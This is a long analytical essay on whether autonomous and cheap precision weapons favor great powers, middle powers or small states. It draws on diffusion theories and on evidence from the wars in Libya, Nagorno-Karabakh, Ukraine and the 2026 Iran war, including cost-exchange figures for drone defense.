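# Do Autonomous Weapons Favor Great Powers or Small States?

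## Autonomous weapons and three theories of who gains from them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had defensive weapons close to this description for decades, and engineers are now working to give the same ability to drones, boats and vehicles that search for targets. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

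Apart from the legal and moral debate, scholars disagree about which states will gain power from autonomous weapons. Some expect the weapons to widen the lead of the great powers, especially the United States and China, because good software and machines require money, computing power and engineers. Others expect them to help small states, which could buy cheap drones in bulk but could never match a great power's fighter aircraft and warships. A third possibility is that middle powers such as Turkey, Iran and Israel, which have a substantial arms industry or regional influence, could gain at the expense of both.

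### What makes a weapon autonomous

The American MQ-9 Reaper is an armed drone, but it is not autonomous, because a remote pilot flies it and decides when to fire. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that a version flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside, because only the software would differ. Counting aircraft is therefore a poor way to find out who has autonomous weapons.

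Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also distinguishes autonomy from simpler kinds of machine action. An explosive on a tripwire responds mechanically to one event. An automated system follows several steps that its programmers set in advance. An autonomous system has more latitude and pursues a goal within limits. In practice these categories are hard to separate. American warships have an air defense mode in which, once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 that countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s but have rarely used the automated modes in combat.

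Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. It falls short of autonomy in the strict sense because a person chooses the target. So far it has mainly been used on FPV drones, which are small, cheap drones that a pilot flies through a video link, usually straight into the target. Jamming often cuts the link just before impact, but software that recognizes the target in the camera image can finish the flight without the link.

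Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, told Jordan Schneider in the interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and members of elite units up to 70 or 75 percent. With software guiding the last few hundred meters, and in some cases the last two kilometers, he said the rate rises above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. Joshi got the pilots' rates from pilots, but he based the software figure on watching the companies and groups that build it, so that figure deserves some caution. Even if the improvement were half as large, the software would give an ordinary conscript much of the accuracy that experts gain through long training.

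The question of who gains from autonomous weapons has three parts: who can get them, whose power rises relative to rivals, and who can then defend or conquer territory. The first concerns what scholars call diffusion, the spread of a military technology and the skill to use it from one armed force to others.

The three theories can lead to different answers about who gains. Horowitz notes that in the mid-19th century every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and that Prussia gained because its army was the first to work out how to combine them. The machine gun helped attackers while only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. A weapon that everyone owns may make a small state much harder to invade even if it leaves that state no stronger relative to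 its neighbor.

### Adoption capacity and precise mass

Horowitz (2010) argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that an armed force can use a new technology only if it has the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this combination adoption capacity.

Applying the theory requires looking at an innovation's unit cost, the origin of its technology, and how much it disrupts the force that adopts it. Large aircraft carriers stay rare because few states can pay for one. Railroads spread quickly because merchants wanted to move freight, so no army could keep a lead in them for long. Stealth, the set of techniques that hide an aircraft from radar, has no commercial market, so only a government can pay for its development, and few have managed it. An innovation is more disruptive if it changes what the force sees as its central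 task or threatens the standing of the officers who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High cost and purely military origin favor rich states, but disruption can put them at a disadvantage because a force that already leads has more established practices to change.

The aircraft carrier is an example of disruption. Britain's Royal Navy, the world's best battleship navy, invented it in 1918, but its officers saw the new ship mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and so overtook the Royal Navy. Money alone was not enough for later entrants. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Still, the winners were two large, rising naval powers, and the disruption shifted power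 only among states that could afford carriers.

One weakness of the theory is that organizational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz concedes that arguments about a military's openness to change risk being circular, because the usual evidence that a force could adopt something is that it did. The scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged him on a related point in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, where the two sides disagreed about whether an organization's size is a fair test of the theory.

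Horowitz applied adoption capacity to AI in 2018. He did not know whether useful military software would grow out of commercial software, so he considered both possibilities. If it does, it will spread fast, because companies have reason to copy one another and many developers publish their tools, as Google did with its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow closely behind. No country would hold a lead in quality for long, so armed forces would compete on numbers and on skill in using the same software.

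The other possibility is that the most important software has no civilian counterpart, as might be true of a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has everyday civilian uses, must be hardened against hacking and deception before militaries can use it in war. If such software is hard to imitate, or if the computing needed to create it is too expensive for all but the richest states, competition stays among the United States, China and Russia. Those three might overtake one another, but Horowitz did not foresee other states closing the gap.

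He also wrote that wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, stand to gain in either case because they struggle to recruit soldiers and would gladly replace them with machines. However, the 2018 article deals with AI in general and leaves weapons that choose their own targets to later research.

By 2024 Horowitz had moved toward the view that the technology spreads fast. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) wrote of an era of "precise mass," Horowitz's term for cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons used in large numbers. They argue that accurate long-range strike stayed close to an American monopoly for so long because a state needed sensors to find the target, aircraft or ships to carry the weapon, and a weapon that could hit, all at once and mostly at great expense. It also needed trained people and a doctrine for using the parts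 together. They scored countries on eight technologies, from ballistic missiles to satellites, and found a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. The scores measure sophistication but not quantity, and Horowitz and Schwartz believe quantity is what has changed. Better manufacturing, commercial satellites, wider knowledge of guidance and progress in autonomy have put the basics of accurate long-range strike within reach of Iran and of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

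Horowitz went further in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, an interview with James Lindsay, saying that essentially any country can now carry out some form of precision strike. He granted that a typical one-way attack drone, a long-range drone that destroys itself on the target, is not as good as an American Tomahawk missile. Horowitz and Schwartz also still see a role for submarines and stealth aircraft, because an enemy has to find them before it can destroy them with cheap weapons.

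The precise mass argument mainly concerns who can get the weapons, and it concerns accuracy more than autonomy. Iran's Shahed-136, a standard example of precise mass, flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch. A pilot steers an ordinary FPV drone throughout its flight. So far, precise mass has needed little of the capability that defines an autonomous weapon.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

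Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that weapons have become too complex for a latecomer to let others pay for research and then copy the result. Copying worked a century ago, they say, and many scholars assume it still does. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can clash with those already there, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

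Copying a weapon saves time and money only if the imitator can acquire the necessary laboratories, test sites and skilled workers without great difficulty, and can also obtain the inventor's know-how. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex. Car makers could switch to aircraft in the First World War, but a modern car plant has little of what is needed to build a stealth fighter. Know-how is now spread across large teams rather than held by single inventors, and much of it is never written down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector or a stolen file would reveal only a fraction of what they knew. The Gillis note that the United States itself needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

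They test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines, the type of engine *Dreadnought* used. Yet within three to five years German yards had matched the design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots hit, compared with 2.3 percent of German shots.

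China took some twenty years to develop the J-20, its counterpart to the American F-22 stealth fighter. When the J-20 entered service in 2017, it had a stopgap engine and, in the Gillis' judgment, features that radar can pick up from the sides and rear. China had advantages that should have made the work easier. Its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data that included stealth fighter designs, and China obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

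That judgment dates from early 2019, and China has advanced since. Christian Curriden (2023), in *Christian Curriden Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's armed forces now produce some of the most effective weapon systems in the world, and Horowitz and Schwartz put Chinese weapons on a par with American ones in many areas. The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and its later progress is broadly consistent with that. The time China needed also makes the argument harsher for small states, because if a country with China's budget needed decades, a country with Estonia's has no prospect of building such an aircraft.

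A stealth fighter may not be a fair test. In 2018, Horowitz called stealth an outlier that has proved uniquely difficult to copy. If so, it would be a mistake to generalize from it to weapons that a workshop can assemble. Horowitz, Pasandideh and the Gillis (2019) debated rising powers' imitation of military technology in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the original article.

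The Gillis had already written about drones, which are closer to autonomous weapons, in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They examined loitering munitions (which circle over an area before they strike), surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. France had spent some fifteen years trying to build its own long-range drone before it bought the American Reaper in 2013. Their summary for a general audience in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), compares counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at the railroad. More than 80 countries had drones by then, but most lacked the communications satellites and command centers to fly them much beyond 100 kilometers, and basic air defenses could shoot them down.

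One of their examples was soon out of date. They wrote that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's older and simpler relative. Within a few years Turkey was exporting the TB2, a reusable medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone that costs millions of dollars, and Azerbaijan flew it in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. But the TB2's export success does not refute their broader claim. They expected most countries to be able to use such drones only against enemies without basic air defenses, or after winning control of the air.

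They were also calm because they thought simple countermeasures stop drones. Terminal guidance matters here because the drone no longer needs a radio link in the last stretch of its flight, where jamming does the most damage.

### Computing power and who needs it

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre names four sources of national power in AI: data, computing power, talent, and the institutions that turn the other three into something useful. Great powers start far ahead in at least computing power and talent.

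The need for compute could keep most states from developing their own autonomous weapons. Horowitz explained that more complex algorithms take more hardware to create. If companies in most countries remain unable to get that hardware, he expected the technology to spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, which would prolong the lead of whoever had it first. If compute decided who gains from autonomous weapons, the United States and China would benefit most and small states would gain little.

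Training a model, the process in which it learns from data, can take enormous computing power, but running the finished model takes far less. Horowitz made the point in 2018 that once training is over, an algorithm works without access to the machines that produced it. A drone can carry all the computing it needs to keep a truck in the center of its camera image. Horowitz told Lindsay that precise mass does not depend on the large language models of leading AI companies, and that no one needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon. A small state can also adapt a model that someone else trained, which costs much less than training one from scratch.

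Compute matters more at higher levels of command. Joshi told Schneider about systems that combine satellite images, radar and phone records into one picture for commanders, and said that American headquarters had helped Ukraine with this work. These systems must process large amounts of data from sensors that few states own, so a small state that builds its own drones may still depend on a great power to know where to send them.

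Scharre's recent statements fit this division. When Rodriguez asked whether cheap automated weapons would let smaller and poorer states threaten much larger militaries, Scharre said the economics were valid and relatively benefit smaller groups. His example, Ukraine's use of explosive boats against Russian warships, shows the effect of low cost rather than autonomy. He also sees a contest over which organizations can adopt AI, not an arms race in AI spending, since AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. Horowitz largely agrees with him on that point.

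### A cheap guided drone and a large swarm

The three theories disagree less when applied to a particular weapon. A cheap drone with terminal guidance, for example, uses mostly commercial parts and is easy to operate, so adoption capacity theory predicts that it will spread widely and that nobody will keep a lead in it for long. The largest gains should go to forces that could not carry out precision strikes before. Scharre's four sources suggest the same outcome, since the drone can run on a modest model.

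The Gillis' theory applies least well to cheap drones, because it depends on small errors having large consequences. Three loose screws can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, but when a cheap drone misses, only that drone is lost. Horowitz and Schwartz reckon that Russia can afford to keep launching Shaheds even if only 10 or 20 percent get through. No air force could keep flying fighters if it lost them at that rate. The Gillis could still answer that hitting single trucks does not change the distribution of power, and that only wealthy states can build the wider system that would.

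Scharre distinguishes 10,000 drones that each find their own target from a networked swarm of 10,000 that cooperate, attack from several directions at once and adjust as the enemy reacts. He expects the shift to cooperation to take decades. The software would have to work with satellites, radar aircraft and crewed forces, and reorganize the swarm whenever the enemy shot down part of it. The Gillis argue that such complexity makes weapons hard to imitate, and in 2019 they predicted that greater autonomy would make imitation harder still. Adoption capacity theory also points to the great powers, but under it the current leader might fail to reorganize and lose its place to a rival, as Britain did with the carrier. All three theories imply that a small state would not build such a swarm first.

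Militaries may not need swarms of drones that communicate with each other, since an enemy can jam or hack the signals between them. Horowitz suggested to Schneider that a force under heavy jamming might prefer to have one person oversee some fifty weapons that fly the last two kilometers on their own and never communicate. If trials and combat show that he is right, swarms, the weapon that most favors great powers, would lose much of their value in the wars those powers would build them for.

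The three theories are weakest on whether autonomous weapons favor defense or conquest. Scharre observed that drones in Ukraine seem to hold the front lines in place because they reveal any force that gathers for an attack, but none of the theories implies that this must happen or that it will last. The theories also barely address quantity. Great powers can buy cheap drones too, and can usually buy more of them. A small state that builds ten thousand drones gains little against a neighbor that builds a million, unless holding ground takes far fewer drones than seizing it.

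## What the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine show

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the same recent wars. In *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, Kinzer wrote that war is becoming "democratized," and pointed to Russia's failure to impose its will on Ukraine and America's failure to crush Iran. Skeptics usually argue, as the Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* does, that drones are overrated because they can't seize or hold ground.

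Both sides are arguing mostly about weapons controlled by people. In nearly all the fighting described below, a pilot flew the drone or a person entered its target's coordinates. These wars are therefore good evidence of what cheap, accurate weapons do for weak states, but only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

### The contest between hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) systematically tests the equalizer view. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two of the five researchers, had previously argued that complex weapons are hard to copy. The paper starts from the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles improved so much that a force could usually hit whatever it could see. Since then, attackers have had to hide from radar while they look for targets, and defenders have had to look for attackers without revealing themselves.

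The defenders' task is difficult because a radar finds aircraft by sending out a signal, which an enemy can trace back to the antenna. A crew that switches its radar off is safer but can't detect aircraft with it. Capable defenders spread several kinds of radar and missile over a wide area and link them, so that one unit can shoot at what another has detected. To get through these defenses, capable attackers use decoys, jamming and hilly terrain.

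In this theory, drones must avoid detection like any other aircraft, and MALE drones are easy to detect. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues noted in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) that Russian early-warning radar can detect one from up to 126 miles away. To get it past good defenses, an air force needs jammers, decoys, intelligence and trained crews, and strong states have more of all of these. The theory therefore predicts that drones further strengthen states that are already stronger than their opponents.

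Calcara and colleagues tested enthusiasts' claims that drones evade air defenses, narrow the gap between weak and strong forces, and eliminate close combat. They used three wars that the enthusiasts had cited.

In western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the UN-recognized government in Tripoli fought General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. Turkey backed Tripoli and supplied it with twelve TB2 drones between May and July 2019. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Russia and Egypt backed Haftar. His forces had Russian-made Pantsir air defense systems from the UAE and destroyed the new drones within a few months. By mid-2020 Tripoli had lost 22 of its 24 drones.

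Tripoli's position improved after November 2019, when Turkey sent Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and the Koral jamming system. The missiles brought down Haftar's drones, Koral jammed his radars, and Tripoli's drones could fly again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews turned off their radars, aimed with cameras instead, and again shot down several Turkish drones, but by then they had lost the campaign. The same model of drone had failed and then succeeded within a year, depending on the other weapons in the field. Foreigners also made, supplied and operated every drone in the campaign, so Libya is better evidence about Turkey and the UAE than about two poor Libyan factions.

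The evidence from Syria is more mixed. Russian forces there disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020, and the Islamic State's small drones did little damage to Russian forces. Turkey did much better in the northern province of Idlib in early 2020. Its troops located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars, and then struck with artillery and about twenty drones. Once the Syrians gave up their phones and passed messages on paper, Turkey lost much of its advantage. Syrian forces with Russian short-range systems also shot down ten Turkish drones in a few days.

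### Nagorno-Karabakh

The third war, in Nagorno-Karabakh, at first seems to be the strongest evidence for the enthusiasts' view. Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020 and won in 44 days, and its videos of drone strikes spread worldwide. The figures below come from Calcara and colleagues, who took their loss counts partly from Oryx, a blog that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and video.

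| | Azerbaijan | Armenia |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending in 2000 | $141 million | $152 million |
| Military spending in 2020 | $2.2 billion | $638 million |
| Armed drones and loitering munitions | Turkish TB2s (number unknown) and about 240 Israeli loitering munitions | A domestic loitering munition, the HRESH |
| Surveillance drones | 36, all Israeli | Small domestic models and Russian Orlan-10s |
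| Some recorded losses | 26 drones shot down, two of them TB2s | About 60 air defense systems in the opening phase; about a third of its tanks |

Azerbaijan used some of the same types of drones that air defenses had shot down in Libya and Syria. They survived in Nagorno-Karabakh largely because Armenia's defenses were poor. Most of Armenia's missile batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not pick out small targets. TB2 drones flew too high for the short-range systems, which could not share what they detected with other batteries. Armenia had also placed its systems far forward in fixed positions.

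Azerbaijan exploited these weaknesses by converting old Antonov An-2 light aircraft to remote control and flying them toward Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track them, Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar signals. Turkish jammers blinded many of the remaining radars. Later in the war, Armenia fielded newer Russian-made missiles and jammers that stopped some drones, but they were too few and came too late.

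Azerbaijan also could not finish the war with drones alone. About 400 of its special forces marched for five days through forest and ravines to reach Shusha, the town whose fall led Armenia to give in. Fog kept the drones away, and the attackers used rocket-propelled grenades, portable anti-tank missiles and artillery to fight some 2,000 defenders in the streets.

Azerbaijan is a small state by world standards, but it bought from two middle powers a capacity for precise strikes that once required a modern air force. Money and a willing supplier mattered in this war, and Armenia could hardly have bought the same drones from Turkey. This was not a case of a weak state overcoming a strong one, because Azerbaijan was the richer side by more than three to one and had Turkish help in planning and running the campaign.

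Autonomy played a small part in Nagorno-Karabakh, where crews flew the TB2 drones by remote control. The closest thing to an autonomous weapon was the Israeli-made Harpy, which searches for radar signals and dives on their source without a person picking the target. Calcara and colleagues list the Harpy among the weapons that destroyed Armenia's more advanced missile systems, but they do not include it in their count of Azerbaijan's fleet.

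### Replies to the skeptics

One weakness of the skeptical case is its narrow scope. A companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), covers only drones above 600 kilograms, on the grounds that the range and payload of smaller ones limit them to tactical effects at most. That leaves out the FPV drones that have since come to dominate the front in Ukraine. These weigh a few kilograms and fly just above the trees, so hills and long-range radar do little to stop them.

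Others argue that drones are so cheap that heavy losses do not matter. Calcara and colleagues partly agree, but argue that a drone good enough to survive modern defenses costs more and is therefore less expendable. They add that guns, shoulder-fired missiles and jammers can bring down simple drones cheaply. Their argument applies better to drones designed to return than to those designed to crash into their targets.

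Ethiopia's civil war is harder for the skeptics to explain. In late 2021 Tigrayan forces advanced to within about 85 miles of the capital. The government obtained armed drones from Turkey, the UAE and Iran and used them to attack convoys on the one paved road that supplied the advance, and the Tigrayans withdrew about 270 miles. The skeptics can reply that the Tigrayans had no integrated air defenses. Drones still helped the losing side recover, but that side was a state with foreign suppliers, and its enemy had no drones.

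### Ukraine's output and Russia's answer

The first months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 went as the skeptics would have predicted. Ukraine's TB2 drones destroyed Russian columns in the opening days, but a Ukrainian pilot called the TB2s "almost useless" once Russia had set up its air defenses. Ukraine then turned to small drones, partly because it was running short of artillery shells.

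Those small drones now cause most of the losses at the front. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, attributes to them 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed and about 80 percent of battlefield casualties. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, gives a similar figure in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) and adds that drone units make up only 20 percent of the force. The airpower specialist Justin Bronk, in his Foreign Affairs essay *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), put the share of casualties lower, at up to 70 percent and only in some parts of the front.

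Production has grown just as steeply. Molloy counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies making 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or 900 times as many. The 2025 figure calls for some caution because it equals the target Ukraine had set for all drones that year, and Zagorodnyuk gives 4 million. Molloy also estimates that Ukraine used somewhat more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year, which leaves much of the claimed output unaccounted for. Even 2.4 million would be 480 times the 2022 output.

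Russia soon caught up. The Washington think tank CNAS found in February 2024 that Ukraine kept out-innovating Russia with commercial technology, but that Russian forces quickly adapted and copied what worked. In June 2024, CNAS concluded that Russia had expanded production in a way Ukraine could not match. A year later, Bronk judged that Russian forces were deploying even more drones than Ukrainian forces were.

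The gap is clearest in long-range attack. Russia builds the Geran-2, its own version of the Shahed-136, whose design it bought from Iran. By April 2026, according to Zagorodnyuk, Russia was launching almost 1,000 long-range drones on some nights, and that year it advertised a goal of up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day. Russia also learned to attack drone pilots. Bronk's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), written for the London think tank RUSI, describes how Russian units find where the pilots are hiding and hit them with artillery, bombs and other drones. Casualties among Ukrainian pilots rose quickly through the spring and summer of 2025.

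This pattern counts against the view that autonomous weapons are an equalizer. The smaller country had most of the new ideas, but the larger one soon had them too and could then build more weapons.

### How much of this is autonomous

The weapons still depend mostly on human operators. Even Zagorodnyuk, who believes a revolution is under way, calls fully autonomous weapons immature and writes that they often fall short of expectations in combat. The autonomy that matters at the front is terminal guidance, which manufacturers have added to FPV drones to defeat jamming.

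If Shashank Joshi's estimates of hit rates are right, a unit of average pilots flying by hand needs five to seven drones for each hit, and a unit with terminal guidance needs little more than one. Terminal guidance would then increase hits at least as much as quadrupling drone production. However, Bronk reports that in most cases only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets. Russia would also offset part of the gain if it fitted similar software to its larger fleet.

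Engineers have found another way around jamming that requires no autonomy. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, so the pilot keeps a clear picture that jammers can't disrupt. The cable limits the range of commonly used models to around 15 miles. Zagorodnyuk considers Russia especially active in this field. At longer distances, Russia steered some of its drones live through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until Ukraine managed to restrict that use in February 2026. Both techniques keep a person in control for longer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if autonomous weapons were about to replace piloted ones.

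Ukraine's most famous drone attack did not depend on autonomy either. On June 1, 2025, more than 100 drones struck bomber bases across Russia, including one about 3,000 miles from Kyiv. Ukraine had hidden the drones in plywood cabins and smuggled them in on trucks. The drivers did not know what they were carrying, according to an essay by Bunzel and Donilon. Ukrainian government sources claimed that the attack destroyed about a third of Russia's long-range bombers and cost Moscow roughly $7 billion.

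A Japan Times (2025) commentary later that month discussed the new conventional wisdom that cheap drones had made expensive weapons obsolete. Ukraine's attack is as good an example as any for the equalizer view, since a weaker state damaged part of a great power's nuclear-capable force. But trucks carried the drones most of the way, people chose the targets, and the plan relied on surprise. Russia has been hardening its airbases since Ukraine's long-range strikes became frequent.

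### Zagorodnyuk and Bronk on what moves the front

Zagorodnyuk argues that a military revolution happens when new technology makes established ways of fighting unreliable. He bases his case on two that have become unreliable, rather than on any one weapon. Western armies expect to move freely once their aircraft control the sky, but in Ukraine neither side can clear out the thousands of drones that fly low over the front, even if it controls the air above them. Armies also expect to break through by massing troops, but drones now spot and strike such a force before it meets the enemy, so Russia has largely switched to assault groups of a handful of soldiers.

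On this account, the change currently favors the defender. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) likewise say that Ukraine's skill with drones played a significant part in halting the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945. Zagorodnyuk also argues that the continued importance of tanks and artillery proves little, because earlier military revolutions did not make all older weapons redundant either. That is a fair point against Calcara and colleagues, who tested the enthusiasts' claims by looking for the end of close combat, which is a demanding standard.

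Bronk accepts that small drones have transformed infantry fighting but doubts that they decide who holds the ground. He argues that Ukraine lost key positions in 2024 and 2025 mainly to glide bombs, winged bombs that aircraft release from a distance. Russian Su-34 jets were dropping hundreds of them a week from more than 40 miles behind the front, beyond the reach of Ukraine's defenses. The bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms and can collapse a deep bunker, which no FPV drone can do. Glide bombs made it very hard for the defenders to hold Chasiv Yar, a fortified hilltop town in the Donetsk region.

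The two accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Drones mostly hit soldiers and vehicles on the move, which helps explain why Russia advances so slowly, but it can still advance partly because its glide bombs kill soldiers who are dug in. Zagorodnyuk counts glide bombs as part of the same trend toward cheap precision weapons. If he is right, the trend also benefits great powers, because the bombs require a fleet of jets to carry them, and Ukraine has no fleet comparable to Russia's.

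Bronk adds that the casualty figures overstate what drones can do on their own. Drones do so much damage partly because minefields, artillery and long-range missiles have already forced Russian troops to spread out and slow down. He expects that Russia could counter the drones much more easily without those weapons. A small state that bought only drones could not count on Ukraine's results.

By mid-2026 the war in Ukraine was in its fifth year and neither side had won. Zagorodnyuk described a phase of few territorial gains and an intense technological race. In July, The Independent's *How glide bombs will shape the future of the war in Ukraine* (2026) quoted a warning that the bombs put virtually any Ukrainian artillery position near the front at risk.

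### The limits of a handful of wars

Calcara and colleagues argued that the three wars they studied were a tough test for skeptics of a drone revolution, because drones had been so prominent in them. If drones had not revolutionized war there, they were unlikely to do so elsewhere. Within about two years, the fighting in Ukraine had shifted to a class of drone they had left out. With so few wars as evidence, one new case can change the conclusion.

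Outside help makes it even harder to tell what the drones achieved. Turkey sent Tripoli jammers and missiles, and from December 2019 it also sent Syrian mercenaries, whose number grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer. Any of these could have saved the city. Ukraine is a large country with Western weapons and money, so a state the size of Estonia could not assume that it would hold out as Ukraine has.

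Comparing different years of the war in Ukraine can give a misleading picture of how much drones helped, because other conditions changed too. In 2022, Ukrainian factories made about 5,000 drones, and Ukraine inflicted major defeats on Russia with artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry. In 2025, the factories made millions of drones, and Ukraine was slowly losing ground. By then it was short of soldiers and shells, and Russia had more troops in the war than at any time since the invasion began. Ukraine would probably have lost ground faster without drones, but there is no way to measure how much faster, because nobody can observe the same war without them.

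## Prices, production and the spread of drones

The argument that drones help weak states rests largely on price. A cheap drone can force a defender to fire a far more expensive weapon. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender spends to stop an attack divided by the amount the attacker spends to carry it out.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, put the price of a Shahed-136 at about $35,000. Suppose an attacker launches 100 of them for $3.5 million and the defender shoots down 80 with one shot each.

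| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Cost of 80 shots | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor missile | $4 million | $320 million | about 91 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | $82 million | about 24 |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | $10 million | about 3 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $0.2 million | about 0.06 |

The last price is the one the law and policy forum Just Security gives for the Sting, a drone that hunts other drones. *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a range of $2,000 to $4,000 for such drones, which is consistent with that price. CSIS also cites Ukrainian officials who put their success rate above 60 percent. At 60 percent, 80 kills would take about 133 drones and cost $0.33 million, still less than a tenth of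 the attacker's cost.

The price of the Shahed is less certain. Cicurel (2026), in *The Eroding Shield*, a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, puts it at $50,000 to $70,000, while Horowitz and Kahn put it at $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot missile costs 160 times as much as a Shahed at the lowest of these prices and 46 times as much at the highest. At any price in this range, the defender pays more than the attacker when it uses missiles and less when it uses interceptor drones.

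The 91-to-1 ratio is also largely hypothetical. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the United States has rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early in the 2026 war with Iran. Crews mostly used guns on helicopters and jets, or air-to-air missiles such as the AIM-120. A ratio of 24 to 1 is still bad for the defender, but it is about a quarter of the figure commentators often quote.

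### Damage, stocks and budgets

The ratio covers only the drones that the defender stops. In the example, 20 get through, and the damage they do may matter far more than the price of the interceptors. Iran struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion, as much as 31,000 Shaheds. Firing a $4 million missile to save such a radar would be well worth the price. Defenders also make expensive mistakes under pressure. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti crews shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack.

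A rich state can also afford a bad cost ratio for longer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated military spending in 2024 at $997 billion for the United States and $7.9 billion for Iran, or about 126 to 1. The hundred Shaheds in the example would cost Iran 0.044 percent of its annual military budget, while shooting down 80 of them with Patriots would cost the United States 0.032 percent of its own. Even in the worst row of the table, then, Iran would spend a larger share of its military budget than the United States would.

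Ukraine is poorer than Russia, which attacks it with Shahed-type drones, so it cannot rely on greater wealth to absorb the cost of defense. The cost ratio in this war favors the great power, which is one reason Ukraine had to find a cheaper defense.

Rich states also can't buy interceptors faster than manufacturers can build them. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025. Boot reports in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days of the war, nearly three years of output at the 2025 rate. CSIS estimates that a new order now takes more than four years from the budget request to the last delivery. During most wars, the number of missiles in storage therefore matters more than the size of the budget.

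### The 2026 war with Iran

The war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders. Iran fired back at more than a dozen countries. By late March, Cicurel counted roughly 3,770 drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and 28 cruise missiles, most of them aimed at the Gulf states.

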